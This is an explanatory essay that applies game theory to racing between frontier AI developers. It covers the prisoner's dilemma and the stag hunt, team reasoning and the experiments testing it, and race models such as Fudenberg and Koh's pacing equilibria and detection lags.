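# How AI Developers Reason About Risks They Share: Joint Interest Against Best Response

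## Two ways to reason about a shared risk

Frontier developers are the companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They compete for customers, investors, staff and computing power, and a company usually gains by releasing a stronger model before its rivals do. They also face shared risks, which are possible losses that would fall on all developers, and often on outsiders, no matter which developer caused them. An AI system that escaped human control could harm every developer and a great many other people. A fault in a test environment that several companies use could mislead them all about the safety of their models, and one company's accident could make the public lose trust in the whole industry.

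A developer facing a shared risk can ask what is best for itself, given what its rivals will probably do, or it can ask what all the developers together should do and then do its own part. The answers often differ, and much of the argument about whether AI companies can slow down, test one another's models or keep a promise of restraint depends on which question a company is actually asking. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has exact terms for this difference.

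### Careful or Fast

Two developers are preparing rival models for a market worth 100. Each must choose Careful or Fast without knowing the other's choice. Choosing Careful means holding the model back until safety work has caught up. If both make the same choice, each earns 50. If only one chooses Fast, it earns 80 and its rival earns 20. Fast development can also cause a disaster, after which neither company earns anything. There is no such risk if both choose Careful.

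Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if one developer is Fast and 30% if both are. A lone Fast developer expects 80% of 80, or 64, and its careful rival expects 80% of 20, or 16. Two Fast developers each expect 70% of 50, or 35.

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, taking the others' choices as given. Here Fast is the best response whether the rival is careful (64 against 50) or Fast (35 against 16), so a developer does not need to guess what its rival will do. Both go Fast and expect 35 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. The joint optimum, the set of choices with the highest total payoff, is for both to be careful, which is worth 100 to the pair instead of 70. This game is a prisoner's dilemma because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer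 mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

If the danger rises to 50% with one Fast developer and 60% with two, a lone Fast developer expects 40, its Careful rival expects 10, and two Fast developers expect 20 each. Careful is now the best response to a Careful rival (50 against 40), but Fast is still the best response to a Fast rival (20 against 10). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria: both developers choose Careful and expect 50 each, or both choose Fast and expect 20 each. Which one they reach depends on whether they trust each other to be careful. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

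If the risk with two Fast developers rises to 90%, each of them expects only 5. A developer with a Fast rival would expect 10 by staying careful, so Careful is then the best response whatever its rival does.

| Risk of disaster (one Fast / both Fast) | Both Careful | Lone Fast | Both Fast | Lone Careful | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 30% | 50 | 64 | 35 | 16 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% / 60% | 50 | 40 | 20 | 10 | Stag hunt |
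| 50% / 90% | 50 | 40 | 5 | 10 | Careful always best |

The joint optimum is the same in every row. The market is worth 100 however the two divide it, so any risk at all lowers the total. Only the best response moves, and it moves at two separate points. Careful becomes the best response to a careful rival once a single Fast developer creates a risk above 37.5%, because 62.5% of 80 is 50. It becomes the best response to a Fast rival only if a second Fast developer adds a great deal of danger: where one creates a risk of 50%, two must create more than 80%. A company whose rival is already racing gives up market share by holding back, and all it removes in return is its own addition to the risk. (With risks of 20% and 75% the game is a different one again, called chicken, in which each developer wants to be the one that races while the other holds back.)

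In the example, a disaster costs the two developers only what they would have earned, and the payoffs leave out people outside the market, who might bear most of the harm. Suppose a disaster also reduced each developer's payoff by a further 100, through legal liability or the deaths of its own people. With the risk of disaster at 20% and 30%, the payoffs would then be 50 for mutual care, 44 for a lone Fast developer, 5 for two Fast ones and −4 for a lone careful one. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt, so increasing the severity of a disaster can change the game, as increasing its probability can.

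In a stag hunt, being careful is a developer's better choice only if its rival is likely enough to be careful too. Let *q* be the probability that the rival is careful. At risks of 50% and 60%, Careful is worth 50*q* + 10(1 − *q*) and Fast is worth 40*q* + 20(1 − *q*). The two are equal at *q* = 0.5, so Careful is better if the rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. The threshold is higher in some other stag hunts. *Team reasoning* (Colman and Gold, 2017), a review of how people manage to coordinate, uses a version by the game theorist Robert Aumann in which mutual cooperation is worth 9, mutual defection 7, lone defection 8 and lone cooperation 0. Cooperation is better there only if the partner is more than 87.5% likely to cooperate.

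This is harder when a developer has several rivals, as frontier developers do, because one Fast company may be enough to cause the disaster. If each of four rivals is careful with probability 0.9, and they choose independently, the chance that all four are careful is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. With eight rivals it is 0.43. A developer could therefore think well of each competitor and still expect at least one to race. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because companies watch one another and react to the same news. They may well hold back together or race together, which would raise both the chance that all are careful and the chance that none are.

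Talking beforehand is of limited help. In the stag hunt above, a developer that goes Fast gets 40 if its rival is careful and 20 if its rival is Fast. It wants the rival to be careful whatever it plans to do itself, so it has reason to promise care even if it plans to go Fast, and a rival that sees this learns little from the promise. Colman and Gold report that a similar argument by Aumann persuaded John Harsanyi, a founder of the theory of how players select among equilibria, that communication will not bring players to the better equilibrium unless they can make enforceable agreements.

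### Which game is AI development?

Defenders of racing often describe AI development as an arms race. They say their side would like to stop, but if it did, a rival would build the technology instead, and that would be worse. They are in effect claiming that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because they hold that building is the better choice whatever the rival does.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation paper, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the claim as a game between two countries, not companies. Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated path towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can stand in for human thought on most or all economic and military tasks. The model assumes that exactly one country gets there first. That country receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount *B*.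 If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of getting there first. If only one accelerates, the slower country gets there first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

Two countries on the baseline path each expect half of *A* plus half of *B*. A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but it also bears the shared loss *c*. If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game has two equilibria, as a stag hunt does. For example, with *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, accelerating alone brings an expected gain of 20 before the shared loss, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 10 and a stag hunt if *c*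 is 30.

Critics of the arms-race picture count the payoffs differently. Let *W* be the value of winning the race, suppose that losing is as bad as winning is good, and let *p* be the probability that the winner's AI escapes control and causes a catastrophe, a loss of *D* to everyone. If nobody builds, everyone gets zero. A lone builder's expected payoff is (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is positive only if *p* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 50% if *D* equals *W*, 10% if *D* is nine times *W*, and 1% if *D* is ninety-nine times *W*.

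The harm of losing the race does not enter this formula, because the crossover depends on whether a developer would build when its rival holds back, and in that case it cannot lose. Fear of a rival's victory explains why a developer would race against others who race, but not why it would race if it were sure they had stopped. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. At that probability, anyone who thinks catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as victory is good is, by their own estimates, in a stag hunt.

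Despite their title, Abraham and colleagues set out both games, and their condition has the same form as the critics'. Both compare what a player gains by racing alone with the expected loss that racing brings on everyone. The two sides differ in how large they assume that shared loss is relative to the prize. For someone who thinks extinction is incomparably worse than any victory is good, the game is a stag hunt even when the probability of extinction is quite low. Someone else may value victory almost as highly as they fear catastrophe, because it would let their own values shape the whole future, or because they are growing old and expect advanced AI to cure ageing. For that person, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma until the risk is near 50%. Measuring AI systems cannot settle this part of the disagreement, because it concerns what people want.

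The two models also define restraint differently. In the RAND model, a country that takes the baseline path may still get AGI, but without the extra danger. In the critics' model, restraint means that nobody builds. A company might agree to a slower, safer race but refuse a pause, or the reverse.

Two further assumptions in the RAND model matter for companies. The first is that the cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival has already accelerated cannot reduce that cost by holding back. This rules out anything like the last row of the table above. Abraham and colleagues say that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one, and the critics' model changes in the same way if a loser's uncontrolled AI can also cause the catastrophe. The second assumption is that the countries share one assessment of the risk, which companies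 plainly do not. If one developer believes the risks are 20% and 30% while its rival believes they are 50% and 60%, the more optimistic developer goes Fast whatever the rival does. The rival would have been glad to cooperate, but if it knows this, it can only choose between a payoff of 20 for going Fast and 10 for holding back, so it goes Fast as well.

Repetition gives a self-interested player a further reason for care. If two players meet in a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, they defect throughout: nothing restrains them in the last round, so nothing restrains them in the one before it, and so on back to the start. If they do not know when the game will end and care enough about the future, each can cooperate for fear of the other's retaliation. AGI complicates this, as Abraham and colleagues point out, because its arrival ends the game. In their repeated model there is a probability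 *p* in each round that AGI does not arrive, and until it does each country earns a return on its ordinary progress: *C* if both keep to the baseline, *F* for a country that accelerates alone, *D* if both accelerate. (These *p* and *D* have nothing to do with the critics'.) If countries fix their paths at the start, mutual restraint is stable when

(1 − *p*)/*p* × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

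With the earlier gain of 20 and shared cost of 10, the ordinary return from mutual restraint has to exceed the return from accelerating alone by only about 1.1 when AGI is distant and *p* is 0.9. The required margin rises to 10 when AGI has an even chance of arriving in the next round. In AI, accelerating alone may well bring the higher ordinary return even at the outset, since a company that releases stronger models sooner tends to sell more of them.

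The threat of retaliation makes the condition for restraint easier to meet. Under a grim trigger strategy, both countries stay on the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. If AGI is distant enough, restraint then requires little more than *C* being larger than *D*. But the threat weakens as AGI approaches, because few rounds remain in which to carry it out. A country also cannot punish a breach it has not noticed, so Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification.

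### Reasoning as "we"

Even if all the developers agree that they are in a stag hunt, a developer that reasons by best response does not know what to do. Its best choice is to match its rival, being careful if the rival is careful and fast if the rival is fast, but the rival is working through the same problem.

The difficulty is easiest to see in a game called Hi-Lo. Two people each pick High or Low without talking. If both pick High they get 2 each, if both pick Low they get 1 each, and if they differ they get nothing. Almost everyone picks High. Yet, as Colman and Gold explain, standard game theory can't show that they should. Player 1 has a reason to pick High only if she expects Player 2 to pick it, and vice versa. The same circular reasoning supports Low.

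A player can't justify choosing High by assuming that the other player is equally likely to choose High or Low. Under that assumption, High is worth 1 on average and Low is worth a half. But if this reasoning were sound, the other player would follow it too and choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption. In their work on choosing among equilibria, Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added a rule that rational players pick the equilibrium that is better for everyone. They regarded the rule as a stopgap, and Harsanyi later gave it up.

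The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed another answer, team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "what should we do?" and then does her part. Gold and Sugden set out the reasoning as an argument in *Theories of Team Agency*. Suppose I belong to a group, and it is common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with it, meaning that each thinks of the group as a single agent with a single aim. Suppose it is also common knowledge that every member wants some measure of the group's success to be as high as possible, and that one particular combination of actions makes it highest. Then I should do my part of that combination. Common knowledge means that everybody knows something, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end.

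In Hi-Lo the best combination is for both to pick High, so each picks High without circular reasoning about what the other will do. In the Careful and Fast game the best combination is for both to be careful, at every level of risk in the table. A team reasoner compares whole combinations of actions, so she can rank her own actions without first predicting her partner's. Trust still matters, because a developer now has to judge whether its rival thinks of them as a group, and that could be just as hard as judging whether the rival will be careful.

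Team reasoning also recommends cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where a best-response reasoner would defect. Gold and Sugden hold that "the action that is best for me is to defect" and "the pair of actions that is best for us is not mutual defection" can both be correct, because they rest on different assumptions about who is acting. A person cannot hold both assumptions at the same time, and there is no obvious neutral standpoint from which to choose between them. In *Team Reasoning*, a survey of the open questions, Gold reports that neither Bacharach nor Sugden believes a person can decide to identify with a group because it serves her goals. Their reason is that goals always belong to some agent, and the dispute is about which agent that is. The philosopher Susan Hurley disagreed. She thought a person can see that a group she belongs to would achieve more of what she wants than she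 could achieve alone.

The theory is most useful to developers when they are unsure how a partner will reason, and its two founders disagree about this case. For Bacharach, identifying with a group happens to a person, depending on how she frames the problem. He uses ω (omega) for the probability that any one player identifies with the group. Players who do so choose whatever maximizes the group's expected total, allowing for the chance that the others are reasoning as individuals.

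An example shows what this involves. Let two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator −3. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the lone cooperator suffers badly, and the group totals are 6, 4 and 1. Suppose that each player cooperates if she reasons as a team member and defects if she does not. Both then cooperate with probability ω², exactly one does with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and neither does with probability (1 − ω)². The expected total is

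6ω² + 2ω(1 − ω) + 4(1 − ω)² = 8ω² − 6ω + 4.

If team reasoners defected like everyone else, the total would be 4 for certain. Cooperation gives a higher expected total only when 8ω > 6, or ω > 0.75. At ω = 0.5, trying to cooperate lowers the expected total to 3 because mismatched pairs have such low totals. At ω = 0.9, the expected total rises to about 5.1. Even then, cooperation is not a best response, because a player whose partner cooperates nine times in ten expects 2.4 from cooperating and 3.8 from defecting.

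The threshold depends on how much a mismatch harms the group. Colman and Gold describe a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone cooperator gets nothing and a lone defector gets 5, while two defectors get 1 each. The pair therefore gets 5 in total with one cooperator and 2 with none, so Bacharach's team reasoner cooperates even if she is certain that her partner will not. The same is true in the Careful and Fast game, where the pair's expected total is 80 if one developer is Careful (a 20% risk) and 70 if both are Fast (a 30% risk). A developer that reasoned in Bacharach's way would stay Careful even if it knew its rival was racing, and would accept an expected 16 for itself instead of the 35 it would get by racing too.

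A board of directors seems unlikely to agree to that, but Sugden's version does not require it. In his account, people reason as a team to gain something they all want, and each does so only with assurance that the others are doing the same. The gain is measured against what each player can guarantee herself whatever the others do. In the same Careful and Fast game, a developer can guarantee itself 35 by going Fast, while mutual care gives it 50. A Sugden-style team reasoner will therefore be careful if it has good grounds to think its rival reasons the same way, and will otherwise protect itself by going Fast. Such grounds could come from public acts of commitment or from long experience of how the others behave.

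### What the experiments found

Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, tested team reasoning against best-response reasoning. Their 81 participants, most of them undergraduates, played for real money against an anonymous partner in the same room. A computer picked one game at random from each experiment, and the researchers paid participants according to their results in that game. Payments averaged about £9.50 for the experiment with stories and £6.50 for the one without.

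Each story offered players five ways to assign money to themselves and their partner. In a story about two friends raising funds for charity, two of the options were to assign £5 to oneself and £6 to one's partner, or £6 to oneself and £4 to one's partner. Two players who both made the first, generous choice got £11 each, compared with £10 each if both made the second, selfish one, but the selfish choice always earned the chooser £1 more. The generous choice gave the pair the highest total, and 59% of players made it, while 35% made the selfish one. In a story about campaigners against a crop-testing site, 49% chose generously and 36% selfishly. The selfish choice was more common in stories about a school prize draw, where 54% made it and 23% chose generously, and a game of poker, where 59% made it and 22% chose generously.

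Fewer than half as many people cooperated in the prize draw as in the charity story, even though cooperation was worth more in the prize draw. A selfish choice earned the chooser an extra £1 in both, but mutual cooperation earned each player £3 more than mutual selfishness in the prize draw and only £1 more in the charity story. The players seem to have responded more to the kind of situation they thought they were in than to the sums, roughly as one would expect from Bacharach's idea of framing.

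The same participants then played five abstract games, with three choices each and no story. Every game had a single Nash equilibrium and another outcome that was better for both players. In the five games, 53%, 57%, 56%, 86% and 54% of participants chose the cooperative strategy, and 15%, 40%, 5%, 7% and 46% chose the equilibrium strategy. The difference was not statistically significant in the second and fifth games. Between 76% and 88% of the cooperators expected their partner to cooperate too. They cooperated even though each could have made another £1 by exploiting that partner.

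*Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, a published comment, argues that the stories cannot show whether these people reason as a team or merely care about their partners. Each player's choice in the stories added a fixed sum to her own earnings and a fixed sum to her partner's, so anyone who simply preferred a larger total would pick the generous option without any team reasoning. The comment is less critical of the abstract games, but it concludes that only some of the players were team reasoners.

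The payoffs support that reading. Some people choose as though their partner were picking at random, which researchers call level-1 reasoning. In the game where 86% cooperated, the cooperative strategy was also the best reply to a random partner, paying £7.33 on average against £6.67 and £6 for the other strategies. In the game where 53% cooperated, the best reply to a random partner was a strategy that was part of neither the equilibrium nor the cooperative outcome, and 32% of players chose it. Level-1 reasoning gives cooperation less support in the remaining games. In one of them, the equilibrium strategy paid more whatever the partner did, as in a prisoner's dilemma, yet players still favoured cooperation by 54% to 46%. Of the five games, this one is the most like a race between developers, and the margin in favour of team reasoning was narrowest there.

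Altruism is a serious alternative to team reasoning as an explanation for cooperation in some games, but not in others. Colman and colleagues show that if players in a standard prisoner's dilemma give 60% weight to their own payoff and 40% to their partner's, cooperation becomes the best response. The same weights make Careful the best response in the Careful and Fast game at risks of 20% and 30%, though only just. A developer would value Careful at 50 against 44.8 for Fast if its rival chose Careful, and at 35.2 against 35 if its rival chose Fast. So a developer that chooses Careful in that game may be a team reasoner or may only be altruistic. In Hi-Lo, the weights change nothing because the two players always receive the same amount, so altruism can't explain why people pick High.

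Repeated play cannot account for these results, since the partners were anonymous and each game was a single decision. It also cannot explain why, as Gold and Sugden report, 40 to 50 per cent of people typically cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once, anonymously and for money. Outside the laboratory, repetition is much harder to exclude. AI companies deal with one another year after year, so a company that keeps an understanding may only be avoiding retaliation.

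Another rival explanation is that people take their own choice as evidence of what others will choose. Someone who thinks "if I cooperate, people like me probably will too" can cooperate without any notion of a team. In *Team reasoning and collective rationality* (2008), a reply to their critics, Colman, Pulford and Rose grant that this could explain their results, but object that it fails to predict the obvious choice in some simple games where the best joint plan gives the two players different roles. Later experiments have not clearly favoured one explanation. Colman and Gold describe two from 2010, one favouring team reasoning and the other level-by-level reasoning, and two from 2014 in which both, along with a third kind of reasoning, helped explain what people did. In a 2012 study, people's choices were consistent with team reasoning in general, but Bacharach's ω did not predict how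 often they made those choices. It would be unwise to apply a threshold such as 0.75 to real companies as if it had been measured.

### Companies and persons

All of this evidence comes from individual people, mostly students, playing for a few pounds. None of it shows a firm reasoning as a member of a team of firms, and Gold lists whether the theory applies to other levels of agency as an open question. The formal argument doesn't rule out firms reasoning this way. Its premises require members that can identify with a group, share an aim and know these things about one another, and a company's managers could in principle decide as "we, the developers".

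Thinking as part of a larger group is probably harder for firms than for individuals. A company is already a team with its own aim and loyalties, and an executive who thinks as part of the industry has to persuade a board and investors who think as part of the company. Experiments that compare groups with individuals tend to find that groups pursue their own payoffs more single-mindedly and compete harder, although there are exceptions. The shared aim is also a problem, because what is best for the developers in total may not be best for anyone else. Companies trying to maximise their joint earnings could raise prices together as easily as they could hold back dangerous models.

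That companies use team reasoning is still a hypothesis. Their conduct in a stag hunt will not test it, because a self-interested developer that trusts its rivals is careful there too. The two ways of reasoning lead to different conduct in a prisoner's dilemma when a breach would go unnoticed. A developer that holds back only for fear of retaliation has no reason to continue once it expects a long detection lag, the time between a breach and its rivals' discovery of it. A team reasoner of Sugden's kind would keep to its part as long as it had assurance that the others were keeping to theirs, and one of Bacharach's kind might keep to it for longer.

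## A model of two firms that can race or pace

A long detection lag gives a developer time to profit from a breach before its rivals respond. The longest acceptable lag depends on what the developer gains in that time and on how dangerous its racing is. The two-choice games above cannot capture this because their players move once and never react. The earliest formal model of an AI race has the same limitation, but a recent one lets the firms watch each other and change speed.

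### The race as a single decision

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team that chooses more safety is less likely to win. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than risk-taking does. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

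Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous by ε, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so its own AI's danger is less likely to matter, and it chooses less safety.

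The formulas give the following risks of disaster when enmity is at its maximum of 1 and μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about capability makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Adding a team usually raises the risk too. The one exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. More teams then make it more likely that the winner is strong and therefore careful. At μ = 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

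All of this depends on each team deciding only once. A team cannot respond to another's restraint with restraint of its own, or punish a team that cheats, so it can use information only to compete.

### Firms that can change speed

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g*, where *g* is between 0 and 1.

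There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. Disasters strike at a rate λ, called the hazard, which stays level or rises as the leader gets further above the threshold. A hazard of 0.7 gives the firms about a 50% chance of surviving one unit of time. A leader that pauses above the threshold remains dangerous until safety catches up.

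A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and falls as its rival's capability grows, at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when they advance together. Firms discount future profit at rate *r*, and development itself costs nothing.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, both firms start on the threshold, and the hazard λ is constant above it. If both pace, moving at speed *g*, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) = 0.5 without any danger, and each firm is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 times its starting rate of profit. If both race, profits grow at 1, but the hazard works like extra discounting, so each firm is worth 1/(2 + λ) times that starting rate. This multiple is 0.435 when λ is 0.3, 0.370 when it is 0.7 and 0.313 when it is 1.2.

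When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

### Two cutoffs

Their main result concerns Markov perfect equilibria. In these, each firm's speed depends only on the present position (the two capabilities and the threshold), and it is a best response from every possible position, including those the firms never reach. Theorem 1 divides the possibilities by the size of the effective hazard:

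- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and in no equilibrium do two firms that start level on the threshold pace for ever.
- From (1 − *g*)(α − β) up to and including (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing from every position is not.

In the example the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0.

The lower cutoff compares two racing firms with two pacing firms. Racing raises each firm's speed by 1 − *g*, which adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth of its profits but exposes it to the hazard. If the hazard is smaller than this gain, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together. Either firm can also guarantee itself at least the payoff from racing together, whatever its rival does. A firm that races from a level start sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same hazard as if both firms raced, and its rival is no further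 ahead than a racing rival would be. At a hazard of 0.3, racing guarantees the firm at least 0.435, so it will not keep to an understanding that offers 0.400.

The upper cutoff concerns a firm that is ahead of a rival who will race whatever happens. If the leader slows from full speed to *g*, it loses (1 − *g*)α of its own profit growth but avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. The rival grows at the same rate either way, so β doesn't affect the comparison. Above the cutoff, avoiding the hazard is worth more than the lost growth, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. The argument holds only if the firm is strictly ahead, because if the two are level and one slows down, the other still advances the frontier.

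These cutoffs also match the games of the previous section. Suppose each firm had to choose speed *g* or speed 1 at the start and keep to it for ever. The profit formula then gives these values:

| Hazard | Both pace | Lone racer | Both race | Lone pacer | Game if speeds are fixed | Equilibria if firms can react |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.435 | 0.303 | Racing always best, and better for both | Racing only |
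| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.455 | 0.370 | 0.270 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.238 | Stag hunt | Pacing, but not universal racing |

At a hazard of 0.7, the fixed-speed game is a prisoner's dilemma, but self-interested firms may still pace if they can see and respond to each other's choices. At a hazard of 1.2, a firm's plan to race whatever its rival does is no longer credible, because the firm would want to slow down if it got ahead.

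Fudenberg and Koh use that last point to derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date, even if firms may base their choices on the whole history of play. A firm can pause, let its rival take the lead, and rely on the rival's own wish to avoid disaster. This option guarantees each firm a minimum payoff, which implies the bound. The proof requires *r* to exceed α and safety to advance at more than half of racing speed. In the example, safety advances at exactly half that speed, so the proof does not apply.

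Two firms that race at a hazard as low as 0.3 have a 26% chance of disaster within one unit of time, and if they never stop, disaster is certain eventually. They accept this because at a discount rate of 3 they value profit one unit ahead at only 5% of profit today. Racing may therefore be terrible for everyone else even when it is better for both firms. The theorem also doesn't rule out every kind of cooperation at low hazard. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when firms can respond to the whole history, racing is the only outcome if *r* plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the example, the sum is 3.3 and the bound is 5, so this result doesn't rule out cooperation.

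When both equilibria exist and the hazard is constant with *r* + λ below α, the firms can also cooperate by taking turns at risky development, each waiting while the other races. Both then earn more than they would by pacing. The firms in the example discount the future too heavily for this to apply, but it shows that an understanding between developers is not necessarily safe.

Faster safety progress favours pacing. At a hazard of 0.7, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the cutoffs to 0.3 and 0.6, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster progress may not be enough to prevent racing if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold. A threshold that rises almost as fast as the racers advance keeps them close to it, so racing becomes less dangerous as it becomes less profitable. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in this case, racing can remain an equilibrium however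 close *g* comes to 1.

The firms' starting position also matters. Two equally capable firms above the threshold can return to safety only by pausing, and they bear the hazard while they wait. At a constant hazard of 0.7, waiting beats racing only if the firms are above the threshold by no more than about 0.035 units of capability, a gap that safety closes in 0.07 units of time. At a hazard of 1.2, the limit is about 0.093. Firms further above the threshold race forever, even in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Two firms might therefore accept a pause early but refuse the same pause later.

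### Slowing down alone

Between the cutoffs, whether a firm does better by slowing down depends on which equilibrium its rival is playing. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with the same values of α, β, *r* and *g* and an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is on the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. It slows to speed *g* while the rival races and draws level after 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 units of time.

During that time the leader's profit neither grows nor shrinks, since *g*α − β is zero, and it earns 0.1504. Discounting reduces the value of whatever comes next to 54.88% of its full amount. If both firms then race, the future is worth 0.3448, and the slowdown is worth

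0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.3448 = 0.3396.

Racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader, and slowing down is worth about 1.5% less if the rival never joins it in pacing. If the rival does join in once they are level, the future from that point is worth 0.400, which raises the value of the same slowdown to 0.370, about 7% more than racing at once. At an effective hazard of 1.2, slowing down is better for the leader even if the rival never joins in, with a value of 0.322 against 0.313 for racing.

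*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, gives more reason for hope about moving first. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find, as UChicago News reported in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer course should lead its competitors to slow down as well. This is compatible with the failed slowdown above. Fudenberg and Koh's leader fails because its rival plans to race regardless, and a commitment helps only where the rival's choice depends on it.

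### The threat behind pacing

Two firms can sustain pacing with a grim trigger, under which both race forever once either one stops pacing. If there is no detection lag, the rival responds immediately, so a firm that starts racing gets no head start, only the value of mutual racing. Pacing can therefore be sustained whenever it is worth at least as much as mutual racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for a wide range of profit functions, provided that the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α.

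The proviso is needed because a threat to race is credible only if racing is still a best response once the race has begun, and at a very high hazard it might not be. The hazard has to be high enough for both firms to prefer pacing but low enough for each to believe that the other would race. Above that level the firms don't need the threat, because neither would gain by racing even if the other always paced.

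Threats worked less well in the RAND model of the previous section, because they lost their force as AGI approached. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no set end, so unless a disaster occurs, firms always have future profit to lose and can always punish a breach.

### When a breach stays hidden

Companies usually have internal models that outsiders have not seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability earns nothing, endangers nobody and is invisible to the rival. A firm can therefore race for *L* units of time before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps permanently because the rival cannot go faster than full speed.

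Let *B*(*L*) be the value of breaking away from joint pacing, counted from the moment the faster models reach the market. At a hazard of 0.7 in the running example, the cheater's profit at first grows at α − β*g* = 1.5. Discounting and hazard together take off 3.7, so its value shrinks at a net rate of 2.2. Once the rival races too, profit grows at only 1 and the net rate is 2.7, but the cheater still has its lead. Adding the two periods gives

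*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−2.2*L*))/2.2 + e^(−2.2*L*)/2.7.

With no lag, *B*(*L*) is 0.370, the value of mutual racing. As the lag grows, it approaches 0.455, the value of racing alone against a rival that never responds. Pacing is worth 0.400, and *B*(*L*) equals this when e^(−2.2*L*) = 0.648, or *L* = 0.434/2.2 ≈ 0.197. Pacing is therefore worth at least as much as cheating for lags of up to about 0.20 units of time. At that point the cheater's lead is about 0.1 units of capability, which raises its profit by roughly 10% for as long as both firms survive.

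The tolerable lag rises steeply with the hazard, from zero at a hazard of 0.5 to about 0.09 at 0.6, 0.35 at 0.8 and 0.61 at 0.9. Proposition 4 shows that no lag is short enough for pacing when the hazard is below the lower cutoff. Between the cutoffs there is a maximum lag (if the hazard always stays below the upper one), and from the upper cutoff onwards pacing can survive any lag. Even a short lag does not guarantee pacing, because joint racing from a level start remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag.

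To convert the model's time units to calendar time, suppose that racing would double a firm's profit every year if its rival stood still. With α = 2, one unit is then about 2.9 years, and the longest tolerable lag is about seven months. But the same conversion implies that the firm values next year's profit at only 35% of this year's, which would make it extraordinarily impatient. The example shows how the lag works, but a regulator cannot use it to determine how many months of secrecy are safe.

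The model probably also understates the harm of secrecy. A company can use an unreleased AI system to speed up its own research, which would make hidden progress worth more than the model assumes. A system can also escape or do damage before anyone sells it. Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress early, for instance through an embedded evaluator.

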